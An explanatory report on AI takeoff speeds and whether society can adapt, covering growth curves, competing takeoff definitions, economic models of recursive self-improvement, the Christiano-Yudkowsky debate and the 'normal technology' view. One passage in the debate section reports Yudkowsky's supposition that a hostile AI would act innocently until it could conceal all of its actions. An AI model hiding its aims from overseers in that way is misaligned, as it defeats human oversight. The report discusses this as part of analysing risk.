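# Does AI Risk Grow Gradually or Accelerate Sharply, and Will Society Have Time to Adapt?

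## What it means for risk to grow gradually or sharply

Artificial intelligence (AI) carries risks that range from fraud and faulty medical advice to cyberattacks, engineered diseases and the loss of human control over very capable systems. Researchers and policymakers disagree about how these risks change as the technology improves. If risk grows gradually, each generation of systems is somewhat more dangerous than the last, its effects appear before the next generation arrives, and laws, technical defences and everyday habits adjust along the way. If risk grows sharply, it rises so steeply or suddenly that serious harm arrives before anyone has finished responding to the early signs. A society that expects years of visible warning can wait for evidence before building its defences, while one that expects only weeks has to build them in advance.

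This disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because writers use words such as "risk", "fast" and "takeoff" to mean different quantities.

### Risk has three moving parts

Climate scientists have had to describe dangers that change over decades, and their vocabulary works well for AI risk too. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) is guidance for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It defines risk as the potential for adverse consequences and traces climate risk to three interacting factors. Hazard is the harmful event or trend, including its frequency and size. Exposure is what the hazard could affect, such as houses on a flood plain. Vulnerability is how badly those houses and their occupants would fare in a flood.

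Flood damage can fall even as rivers flood more often, if people move away or build better defences and warning systems. Reisinger and colleagues therefore tell authors not to write that flood risk has risen if they have studied only the floods. Anyone who assumes that exposure and vulnerability stay fixed should say so, because changes in society can even affect whether risk rises or falls.

The risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks can be split into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hazard is the number and skill of break-in attempts, exposure is the set of systems that attackers can reach, and vulnerability is the share of those systems with an unrepaired flaw. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts in a year and 40% succeed, which makes 40 break-ins. If attempts double every year, there will be 800 in the third year after that. If defenders have meanwhile learned to repair flaws faster and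 only 5% of attempts succeed, there will again be 40 break-ins, so the harm will not have grown even though attempts have grown eightfold. Harm can also grow while attempts and the success rate stay constant, if hospitals and power companies connect more of their equipment to the internet.

In its later assessment, the IPCC put new emphasis on responses, which can alter each of the factors. It also treated responses as a source of risk, since a policy may fail or cause harm elsewhere.

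### Five shapes of growth

Each factor can follow its own curve. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so its doubling time stays constant. In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps getting shorter. An S-curve starts out like an exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling. A step stays flat, then jumps.

Every curve in the table starts at 1. The exponential curve doubles every year. The superexponential curve takes a year to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The S-curve has a ceiling of 20.

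| Shape | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Superexponential | 1 | 2 | 4.3 | 10 | 29 | 96 | 415 |
| S-curve | 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 15.4 |
| Step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A short run of data is compatible with very different futures. After one year, every row except the step is close to 2. After two years, the exponential and the superexponential still differ by less than a tenth, which ordinary measurement error could hide, but by year six they differ more than sixfold.

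The doubling times in the superexponential row (1 year, 0.9, 0.81 and so on) add up to ten years, so the formula gives an infinite value at year ten. No real quantity does that, so a superexponential trend has to slow at some point. Forecasters need to estimate how far it gets before then.

### From a yearly rate to a cumulative risk

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a given harm happens, provided it has not happened yet. Despite the similar name, it is broader than "hazard" in the IPCC's sense, because exposure and vulnerability also affect whether the harm occurs. To find the probability P that the harm happens at least once over a period, add up the hazard rate over that period and apply

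P = 1 − exp(−sum of the hazard rate over time).

The exponential comes from multiplying the probabilities of avoiding the harm in each short interval. Each probability is one minus a small number, and the product of many such terms approaches exp(−S), where S is the sum of the small numbers. If the rate changes smoothly, S is the area under its curve.

If the hazard rate is constant at 1% a year, it sums to 0.03 over three years and 0.06 over six, so P is about 3% and 6%. If the rate starts at 1% and rises smoothly, doubling each year, the area under the curve is 0.10 after three years and 0.91 after six, so P is about 10% and 60%. (If the rate rose only once a year, from 1% to 2% to 4% and so on, P would be about 7% and 47%.) Extending the period from three years to six therefore about doubles the risk when the rate is constant, and multiplies it by about six when the rate doubles smoothly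 each year.

Defences also delay risk by different amounts on the two curves. If the hazard rate is constant, a measure that halves it doubles the time before cumulative risk reaches any given level. If the rate doubles every year, the same measure adds roughly one year.

The formula fits decisive risk, where one abrupt event causes catastrophe, better than accumulative risk, where many smaller harms weaken institutions until they fail.

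### Soon, fast and discontinuous

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. "Slow" and "fast" describe how long takeoff lasts, not when it starts. A slow takeoff could start next year and last thirty years, while a fast one could start in 2070 and end within a week.

People confuse how gradually AI progresses with how soon advanced AI arrives. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon (2024) admitted to having long misheard "slow takeoff" as a claim about calendar dates, and predicted that policymakers would make the same mistake. The post includes an argument that if developers use AI to improve AI from early on, progress is smooth and may reach the same capabilities sooner than if they began doing so seriously only near the end. Raemon preferred the terms "smooth"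 and "sharp". One reader, however, replied that they had always taken "fast" to mean the slope of the curve.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND, that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon does not mean that the path from there to much greater ability will be discontinuous. They use AGI mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

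A discontinuity is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, measures its size by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a forum glossary, quotes her definition in full. On a trend that doubles every year, a sudden eightfold gain is a discontinuity of three years. Growth can also be very fast but smooth, as in the exponential row of the table, which grows 64-fold in six years without a discontinuity.

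Grace's measure depends on the choice of baseline, and she leaves that choice to judgement. The economist Robin Hanson sees economic history as a series of growth modes, each faster than the one before. On this view, an observer in 1800 who extrapolated from the previous century would have badly underestimated growth in the next, although one who looked further back might have been less surprised by the acceleration.

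### The capability curve and the harm curve

Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it that way, but harm depends on use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. By their account, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

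The delay between these stages can be long. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American manufacturing in which sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after manufacturers first adopted electricity. They also warn against assuming the same delay for software, which companies can distribute almost at once. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Because dangerous capabilities can cause harm before they are widely deployed, Sarma and colleagues would tie safety and security measures to capability, and let labour and education policy follow the economic evidence.

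### Three ways to time a takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time a system takes to go from roughly human-level intelligence to intelligence that vastly exceeds that of present-day humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to give governments time to react and to let developers test gradually stronger systems, so that everything would not depend on one trial.

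His categories are hard to apply. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous, and a takeoff of three weeks falls between "fast" and "moderate". The starting point is also unclear. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* includes an objection from the researcher Tobias Baumann, who expects AI to pass humans in some fields well before others, so that there is no single moment when it reaches human-level ability.

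Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined takeoff speed in 2018 by economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's current rate, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an upheaval. The glossary's term for the case where output never doubles within a year is "no takeoff".

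In a simple model economy, the growth rate of AI output can determine whether takeoff is slow or fast. Suppose human output grows by 3% a year, and AI output adds to it and triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output has nearly caught up with human output. Total output has grown 2.2-fold over the previous four years, so this is a slow takeoff. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output is only about an eighth of human output. Total output has grown by only 26% over the previous four years, so this is a fast takeoff, even though there is no break in the trend in either case.

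Even Christiano, the best-known defender of the gradual view, gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance at the time of *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That article recounts his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a sudden transition.

Tom Davidson chose another pair of endpoints in his 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He starts counting when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and stops when it could do the same for all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power for AI to replace everyone who does those tasks. Davidson calls the 20% mark fairly arbitrary. If the mark were 5%, a single success such as self-driving vehicles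 might be enough to reach it, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. He considered measuring how long economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year instead, but noted that AI might improve explosively while bottlenecks delayed its effect on output.

This interval ends about where Bostrom's begins, and readers confuse the two. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe Davidson's takeoff as the time from human-level to substantially superhuman AI, a period Davidson discusses but explicitly separates from his main question. In 2023, his median estimate for the step from 20% to 100% of tasks was three years, with a one-in-ten chance that it would take less than about four months and the same chance that it would take more than twenty years. He expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than one year.

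The same future can be gradual by one definition and sharp by another, as two hypothetical examples show. In the "open" future, AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks arrives in year 0, and firms adopt it eagerly. World output doubles between years 3 and 7. AI that could automate all cognitive tasks arrives in year 8, and a superintelligent system follows ten days later. Output doubles within a single year only after that. In the "closed" future, developers keep their best systems in the lab. Those systems go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in eighteen months and reach superintelligence three years later, while the world economy grows at its usual pace. The developers then release the technology, and output doubles in a year.

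| Measure | "Open" future | "Closed" future |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: human level to superintelligence | Ten days: fast | Three years: moderate |
| Christiano: four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | Yes: slow | No: fast |
| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | Eight years: slower than four in five of his simulations | Eighteen months: about half his median |

The "open" future unfolds slowly by economic measures, but a regulator has only ten days to act at its most dangerous point. In the "closed" future, outsiders have several years, but they could learn little about this from economic statistics.

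### Time available and time needed

We can't tell from these measures alone whether society can adapt, because they describe only the technology. Adaptation depends on both the time available between the first clear sign of a danger and serious harm from it, and the time needed for institutions to notice the danger, decide what to do and put a working defence in place.

If the danger on each of the five curves becomes clear at a level of 1 and does serious harm at 64, linear growth leaves 63 years to respond. Exponential growth leaves six years, and superexponential growth leaves about four years and eight months. The S-curve never reaches 64, and the step leaves no time if the jump is the first sign of danger. An institution that needs five years to respond would finish a year early under exponential growth and about four months late under superexponential growth. Those two curves are almost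 indistinguishable for the first two years, when the institution would be deciding how urgently to act.

The faster a danger doubles, the more it grows during a fixed delay. Over a five-year response, a danger that doubles every year grows 32-fold, and one that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold. Calendar time alone can mislead, which is one reason Baumann, as *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports, allows for "political time", a measure that adjusts for the rate of social change. Two years may be plenty of time for a software company to fix a flaw but far too little for governments to negotiate and enforce a treaty.

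The time society has to adapt also depends on who can see the danger. Sarma and colleagues single out fast progress inside laboratories combined with slow deployment as a worrying case, because outsiders would learn little about the gains until developers released them. This secrecy would leave everyone outside the laboratory less time to adapt, even if capabilities grew at the same pace.

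## Models of AI that speeds up its own development

The main theoretical reason to expect a sharp rise in capability is that AI can do AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow. Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the general process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. An intelligence explosion is the strong form, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less.

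Good's conclusion does not follow from his premise, because the remaining improvements may be harder to find than those already made. Each gain could then take longer than the last, even with better machines working on it. Economists had already studied this problem in other industries, where research effort grows while new ideas get harder to find, and most models of AI progress use their equation.

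### The feedback equation

Researchers usually measure the level of AI software, A, by how little computing power, or compute, developers need to train a model to a given standard, so A doubles when new methods halve the compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

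The equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general, is

dA/dt = c × A^(1−b) × R^a.

The left side is the speed at which software improves. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a is the return to effort. If a = 1, doubling the effort makes software improve twice as fast. Economists usually assume that a is no more than 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b is how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(−b) × R^a. With b = 1 and a fixed research staff, that rate halves every time A doubles, so a developer has to keep hiring to keep percentage growth steady.

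Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(a−b). Growth speeds up if a is larger than b, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if a is smaller.

The time A takes to double is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so each doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. With b = 1 and a = 1.2, that factor is 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. Like the superexponential curve in the previous section, A would then reach infinity in a finite time unless something limited its growth. That time is 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times the length of the first doubling. With a = 0.8, the factor is 1.15, so each doubling takes about 15% longer. In the table, b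 is 1 and the first doubling takes one year.

| Return to effort (a) | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 years | 1.7 years | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 years | 0.57 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |

After two doublings, the top and bottom rows are only about three months apart.

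The ratio a/b determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference a − b determines how strongly. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the ratio is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the one before, and the whole series takes about 15 times as long as the first doubling.

Even if the ratio is below 1 and progress does not accelerate, years of progress could still happen in months. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* appeared on 28 September 2026. Its more than 20 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They point out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because developers can copy AI systems and run them in parallel. If R jumps a thousandfold and a = 0.8, the growth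 rate jumps about 250-fold. The rate then falls, but it would not return to its old level until A had risen a trillionfold, and some limit outside the equation would surely slow progress before that.

### Estimating the return to effort

Researchers can't observe a or b directly, but they can estimate the ratio a/b from growth rates. If software improves at a steady percentage rate, growing effort must be exactly offsetting growing difficulty, so a times the growth rate of effort equals b times the growth rate of software. The ratio a/b therefore equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

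Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought have made estimates from the history of software and AI algorithms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these studies indicate that earlier ideas do not make new ones easy enough to find for growth to accelerate without some other feedback. Economists found the same in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. In the notation used here, b is above zero, but a may or may not be larger than b.

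Cunningham and colleagues estimate a/b by assuming that software efficiency triples every year. The staff of the leading laboratories and the world's stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so a/b is about 1, on the border. But the software figure is uncertain. Other estimates they list range from 1.5-fold a year for the initial training of small models to tenfold for the whole development process. If effort triples each year, those two figures imply values of a/b of 0.4 and 2.1.

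The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more research spending than the one before, according to the economics blog Noahpinion. Using an economic model of recursive self-improvement, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. But steady progress gets more expensive whenever ideas get harder to find (b is above zero), even if the return to research effort (a) is twice as large as b. Both sides can therefore accept that costs are rising, and they disagree about how steep the rise is compared with the return to effort.

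That return might be low for AI researchers in particular. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam looked at experiments in which many AI agents work in parallel. The extra agents solved problems faster, but they helped much less with harder problems, and the benefit sometimes appeared to level off. Naam admits that the experimental data are thin. The value of a matters because a thousandfold increase in agents speeds up progress a thousandfold if a = 1, about 32-fold if a = 0.5 and only eightfold if a = 0.3.

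### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers mostly learn whether an idea works by training models and measuring the results, which takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. A million automated researchers with no additional chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

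Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how readily one input can stand in for another: if researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a developer raises the amount of compute per researcher by σ%. Suppose research effort depends equally on labour L and experimental compute E, so that

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

(At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of L × E.) The table shows how much research effort grows when labour increases and compute stays fixed.

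| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times the effort | 266 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |

If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits effort, here to twice its starting level, however many researchers there are. In the middle row effort has no limit, but it rises only with the square root of labour, so the feedback is weaker than in the simple equation and growth accelerates only if a/b exceeds 2. Small increases in labour don't distinguish the cases very well, since all the values in the first column lie between 1.8 and 4.3.

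In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments must get larger as AI models do.

A hypothetical example shows that the same laboratory accounts can give different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, depending on whether experiments must be close in scale to the best models. Suppose pay doubles relative to the price of compute, and a laboratory responds by giving each researcher four times as much compute. The laboratory seems to substitute compute for labour easily, with σ = 2. But suppose the best models also require four times as much compute as before, and an experiment is informative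 only at a similar scale. Each researcher then runs the same number of experiments as before, even though the cost of an experiment has doubled relative to pay. Measured in experiments, the laboratory has not substituted at all, and σ = 0.

Fixed compute could also stall the loop if new methods help only at ever larger scales, because AI researchers could keep inventing them and still have too few chips to benefit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Hans Gundlach and others that many past software gains were larger for big training runs than for small ones. But developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up at the time, and might have found others if chips had been scarce.

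Compute can also grow. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes feedback through chip technology and chip production as well as through software. More capable AI also brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect these wider economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and say that shortages of power or capital may constrain them.

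### Tasks that resist automation

The feedback equation assumes that AI does all of the research. In a well-known model, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones consider what happens if it does only part. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains that, in their model, growth accelerates without end only if machines can do all of invention. If people still have to do some sufficiently important part, growth settles at a steady rate.

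If AI does 80% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 20% at their old pace, AI research goes five times faster. If AI does 99%, it goes a hundred times faster. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, which are presumably the hardest.

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model includes partial automation in its forecast of takeoff. He measures AI progress by growth in "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them. The length of takeoff depends on how quickly developers cross that gap, which would take almost six years if effective compute grew fivefold a year and two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. Davidson thought that growth would probably exceed the lower rate and could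 reach the higher one.

He expected AI research to be easier to automate than the average job. He guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might be speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, and that the speed-up would keep growing. In his simulations, this feedback shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

The size of the gap in training compute between modestly useful AI and AI with full human ability is more speculative. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, and if AI models scale in a similar way, the gap might be only tenfold. But AI is already far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. It could automate the 20% of tasks that suit it best long before it could do the rest, which would make the gap much larger.

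Uneven progress can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need no compute at all, the total falls only by half. Progress is rapid for a while and then stops until AI can help with the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest early gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making existing models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model.

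### The time each generation takes

Even if a is larger than b, A becomes infinite in a finite time only because the equation treats progress as continuous. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) instead models progress in steps, in which developers train a system that helps to build the next one, and so on. If every generation takes the same time, only a finite number fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A cannot become infinite by then, however large the steps are. A can become infinite only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period (for example, generations lasting 1 year, ½ a year, ¼ of a year and so on take two years in total).

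This seems very unlikely because training and testing a large model take time. If a is again 1.2, but each doubling of A requires one new generation of AI and no generation takes less than three months, the first ten doublings still take 5.8 years. After that, A doubles every three months. By 7.7 years, when A would reach infinity under the simple equation, it has grown about 200,000-fold.

A fixed generation time still allows very fast growth if better systems make bigger improvements. Suppose a system's capability, A, starts at 1 and each generation adds A² to it. The next four values are 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and if each generation takes three months, A reaches the last of these after one year. The curve never becomes vertical, but that makes little practical difference to an institution that needs several years to respond.

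### How strong the loop was in 2026

AI does only part of today's AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. They multiply a/b by two further quantities: how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to software efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. (In the simple equation the two extra quantities multiply to 1, because effort rises in proportion to A.)

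The analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Past data suggest that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If a/b is 1, the loop sustains itself when each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

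The actual gain was probably smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, or roughly 60% of the strength required. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They also note that labour is only one input to research, so research output rises by less than staff productivity.

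But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming much more useful to researchers, so the current value may be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Noahpinion also reports that a more recent assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributes most of a recent acceleration there to AI.

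Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts it much further from the threshold. His model differs from that of Cunningham and colleagues, so the figures are not directly comparable. In their framework, though, a shortfall of that size would mean that AI had made research effort only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive since early 2025. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore depend on how much one trusts the engineers' own estimates.

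The GovAI paper takes a more worried view, partly because it looks further ahead. It argues, on what it calls preliminary evidence, that fully automated research could overcome both diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks. A feedback loop that is too weak to overcome them while people do most of the work could become strong enough once AI does all of it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, gives one reason to expect this soon. In fields where AI can practise on problems with checkable answers, such as competitive programming, it went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years, and Patel thinks AI research also offers such problems. Cunningham and colleagues are less sure that this is true of major breakthroughs or of "taste", the judgement about which ideas are worth trying.

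### Before the steep part: Christiano and Yudkowsky

People who agree that AI will speed up its own development can still disagree about how much will change before AI becomes great at improving itself. Christiano expects a lot to change. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he argues that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, and that even mediocre self-improvement will speed up research. He also argues that developers compete to make their systems useful, so if a small change could make a product ten times better, someone would already have made it. That leaves no large amount of unused ability for a later system to unlock all at once.

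Yudkowsky expects the steep part to come with little economic warning. In a written exchange with Christiano in 2021, he said he expected the world economy to keep growing at around 5% a year until a sudden catastrophe. He accepted that there would be precursors but denied that a system with 95% of the technology would have even 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aircraft, but those prototypes did not fly 80% slower. Similarly, no earlier cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of its transactions.

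He also thought that institutions would hold back moderately capable AI. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads, and designing vaccines faster would change little because trials and approvals take most of the time. An AI system with hostile aims would also wait, doing nothing suspicious while it could conceal only 95% of its actions and acting once it could conceal all of them.

Much of the debate was about the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains mainly in size, yet only humans build nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky took this to suggest that a modest change in design can produce a huge range of abilities at once. Christiano replied that evolution had never been selecting for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities remained unused until humans evolved, whereas AI developers constantly look for such improvements.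 Yudkowsky answered that the human case still proves that designs of this kind exist, and that developers might find one before weaker systems have time to change the economy.

In terms of the feedback equation, Christiano expects research effort to rise smoothly with A from early on, while Yudkowsky expects it to respond weakly until AI becomes sufficiently general and then very strongly. The equation is compatible with both views. The loop begins to accelerate when a − b rises above zero, but if the rise is slow, this threshold is easy to miss. When a − b reaches 0.01, each doubling takes only 0.7% less time than the last, a difference no one would notice in real data.

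Events up to 2026 support part of each view. As Christiano predicted, AI was doing substantial work in AI research well before it could do all of that work. But Cunningham and colleagues observe that AI's measured contribution to economic output is still small compared with its measured abilities, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described.

Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, still regards the generality of intelligence as the key question. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he asks whether a system that becomes superhuman in a few areas can then easily learn everything else, or whether developers must work on each area separately. He doubts that large gains in mathematics and coding would soon transform the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues model a similar possibility, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms while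 its broader abilities lag for lack of suitable data. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### Inputs that nobody outside the laboratories can measure

In a METR (2026) note on the work, two of the paper's authors describe their calibration as "very loose". They are least certain about how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. They find none of the arguments for a bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

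Much of the missing information is in company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI systems for research, so they could not properly calculate the growth of research effort. Estimates of the compute used to train models released since 2024 are uncertain, which makes it hard to separate recent software progress from the effects of bigger training runs. The best way to measure σ would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but that is expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The GovAI paper proposes that governments require companies to report how far they have automated research, how fast their AI is progressing and how they allocate research spending.

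Even with better accounts, it would be unclear what A should measure. Forethought notes that the usual equation describes a growing number of AI researchers but doesn't allow for each one becoming more intelligent, so it may understate how fast progress could become. Intelligence also has no natural unit. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

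For now, plausible changes to the inputs could reverse the answer. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, and effort still triples, the threshold drops from 15% per ECI point to about 7%, and the observed 9% is above it. If AI has made research effort twice as productive since early 2025 instead of four times, the observed figure is only about 4%, which is below both thresholds.

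## Arguments about how capability turns into harm

How fast AI improves does not by itself determine how fast harm grows. A capability causes harm only after someone uses it or loses control of it and the safeguards against that harm fail. These steps can take so long that a sudden jump in capability changes little for years. Safeguards can also hold for a long time and then fail together, so that harm jumps while capability rises steadily.

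### Delays between invention and everyday use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for gradual harm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it will transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can and should stay in control of it.

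Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into four stages. Researchers invent new methods, and developers turn the methods into products. Individuals and firms then adopt the products, and finally whole organisations, laws and social norms adapt to them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the obstacles that slow it.

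| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | A system that can do a task may still do it unreliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and risky uses need care |
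| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Developers can't always finish one stage before starting the next. Narayanan thinks AI has little more to learn from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so people must use a product before its developers can make it reliable. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades.

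Access to a product is only the start of adoption. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after "thinking" models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Institutions can be even slower to adopt new technology. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious downsides of not modernising it.

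How much such delays smooth the growth of harm depends on how capability grows. Suppose capability jumps overnight, and firms take anywhere from zero to ten years to adopt it, spread evenly. The effect on society then builds up by a tenth of the jump each year instead of arriving all at once. Now suppose capability doubles every year, and each improvement reaches firms with the same spread of delays. In the long run, the effect is about a seventh of what immediate adoption would produce, but it still doubles every year, so the delays only postpone it by about 2.8 years.

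The later stages can slow the growth itself only if they have limits that better AI cannot remove. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such limits exist. Earlier technologies have already sped up many of the tasks that AI does well, so the remaining bottlenecks are often regulation or other outside constraints. In competitive fields such as law, both sides may use AI to do more work against each other, with little benefit to anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor pay little attention to recursive self-improvement because an AI system cannot remove these obstacles by improving its own design. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if developers achieve recursive self-improvement.

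### Attackers and laboratories do not wait

A criminal who wants to use AI to break into a hospital's network does not have to retrain staff, satisfy a regulator or reorganise a company. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but is much more worried about misuse. They say their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more and on how well society can withstand attacks, rather than on slow adoption.

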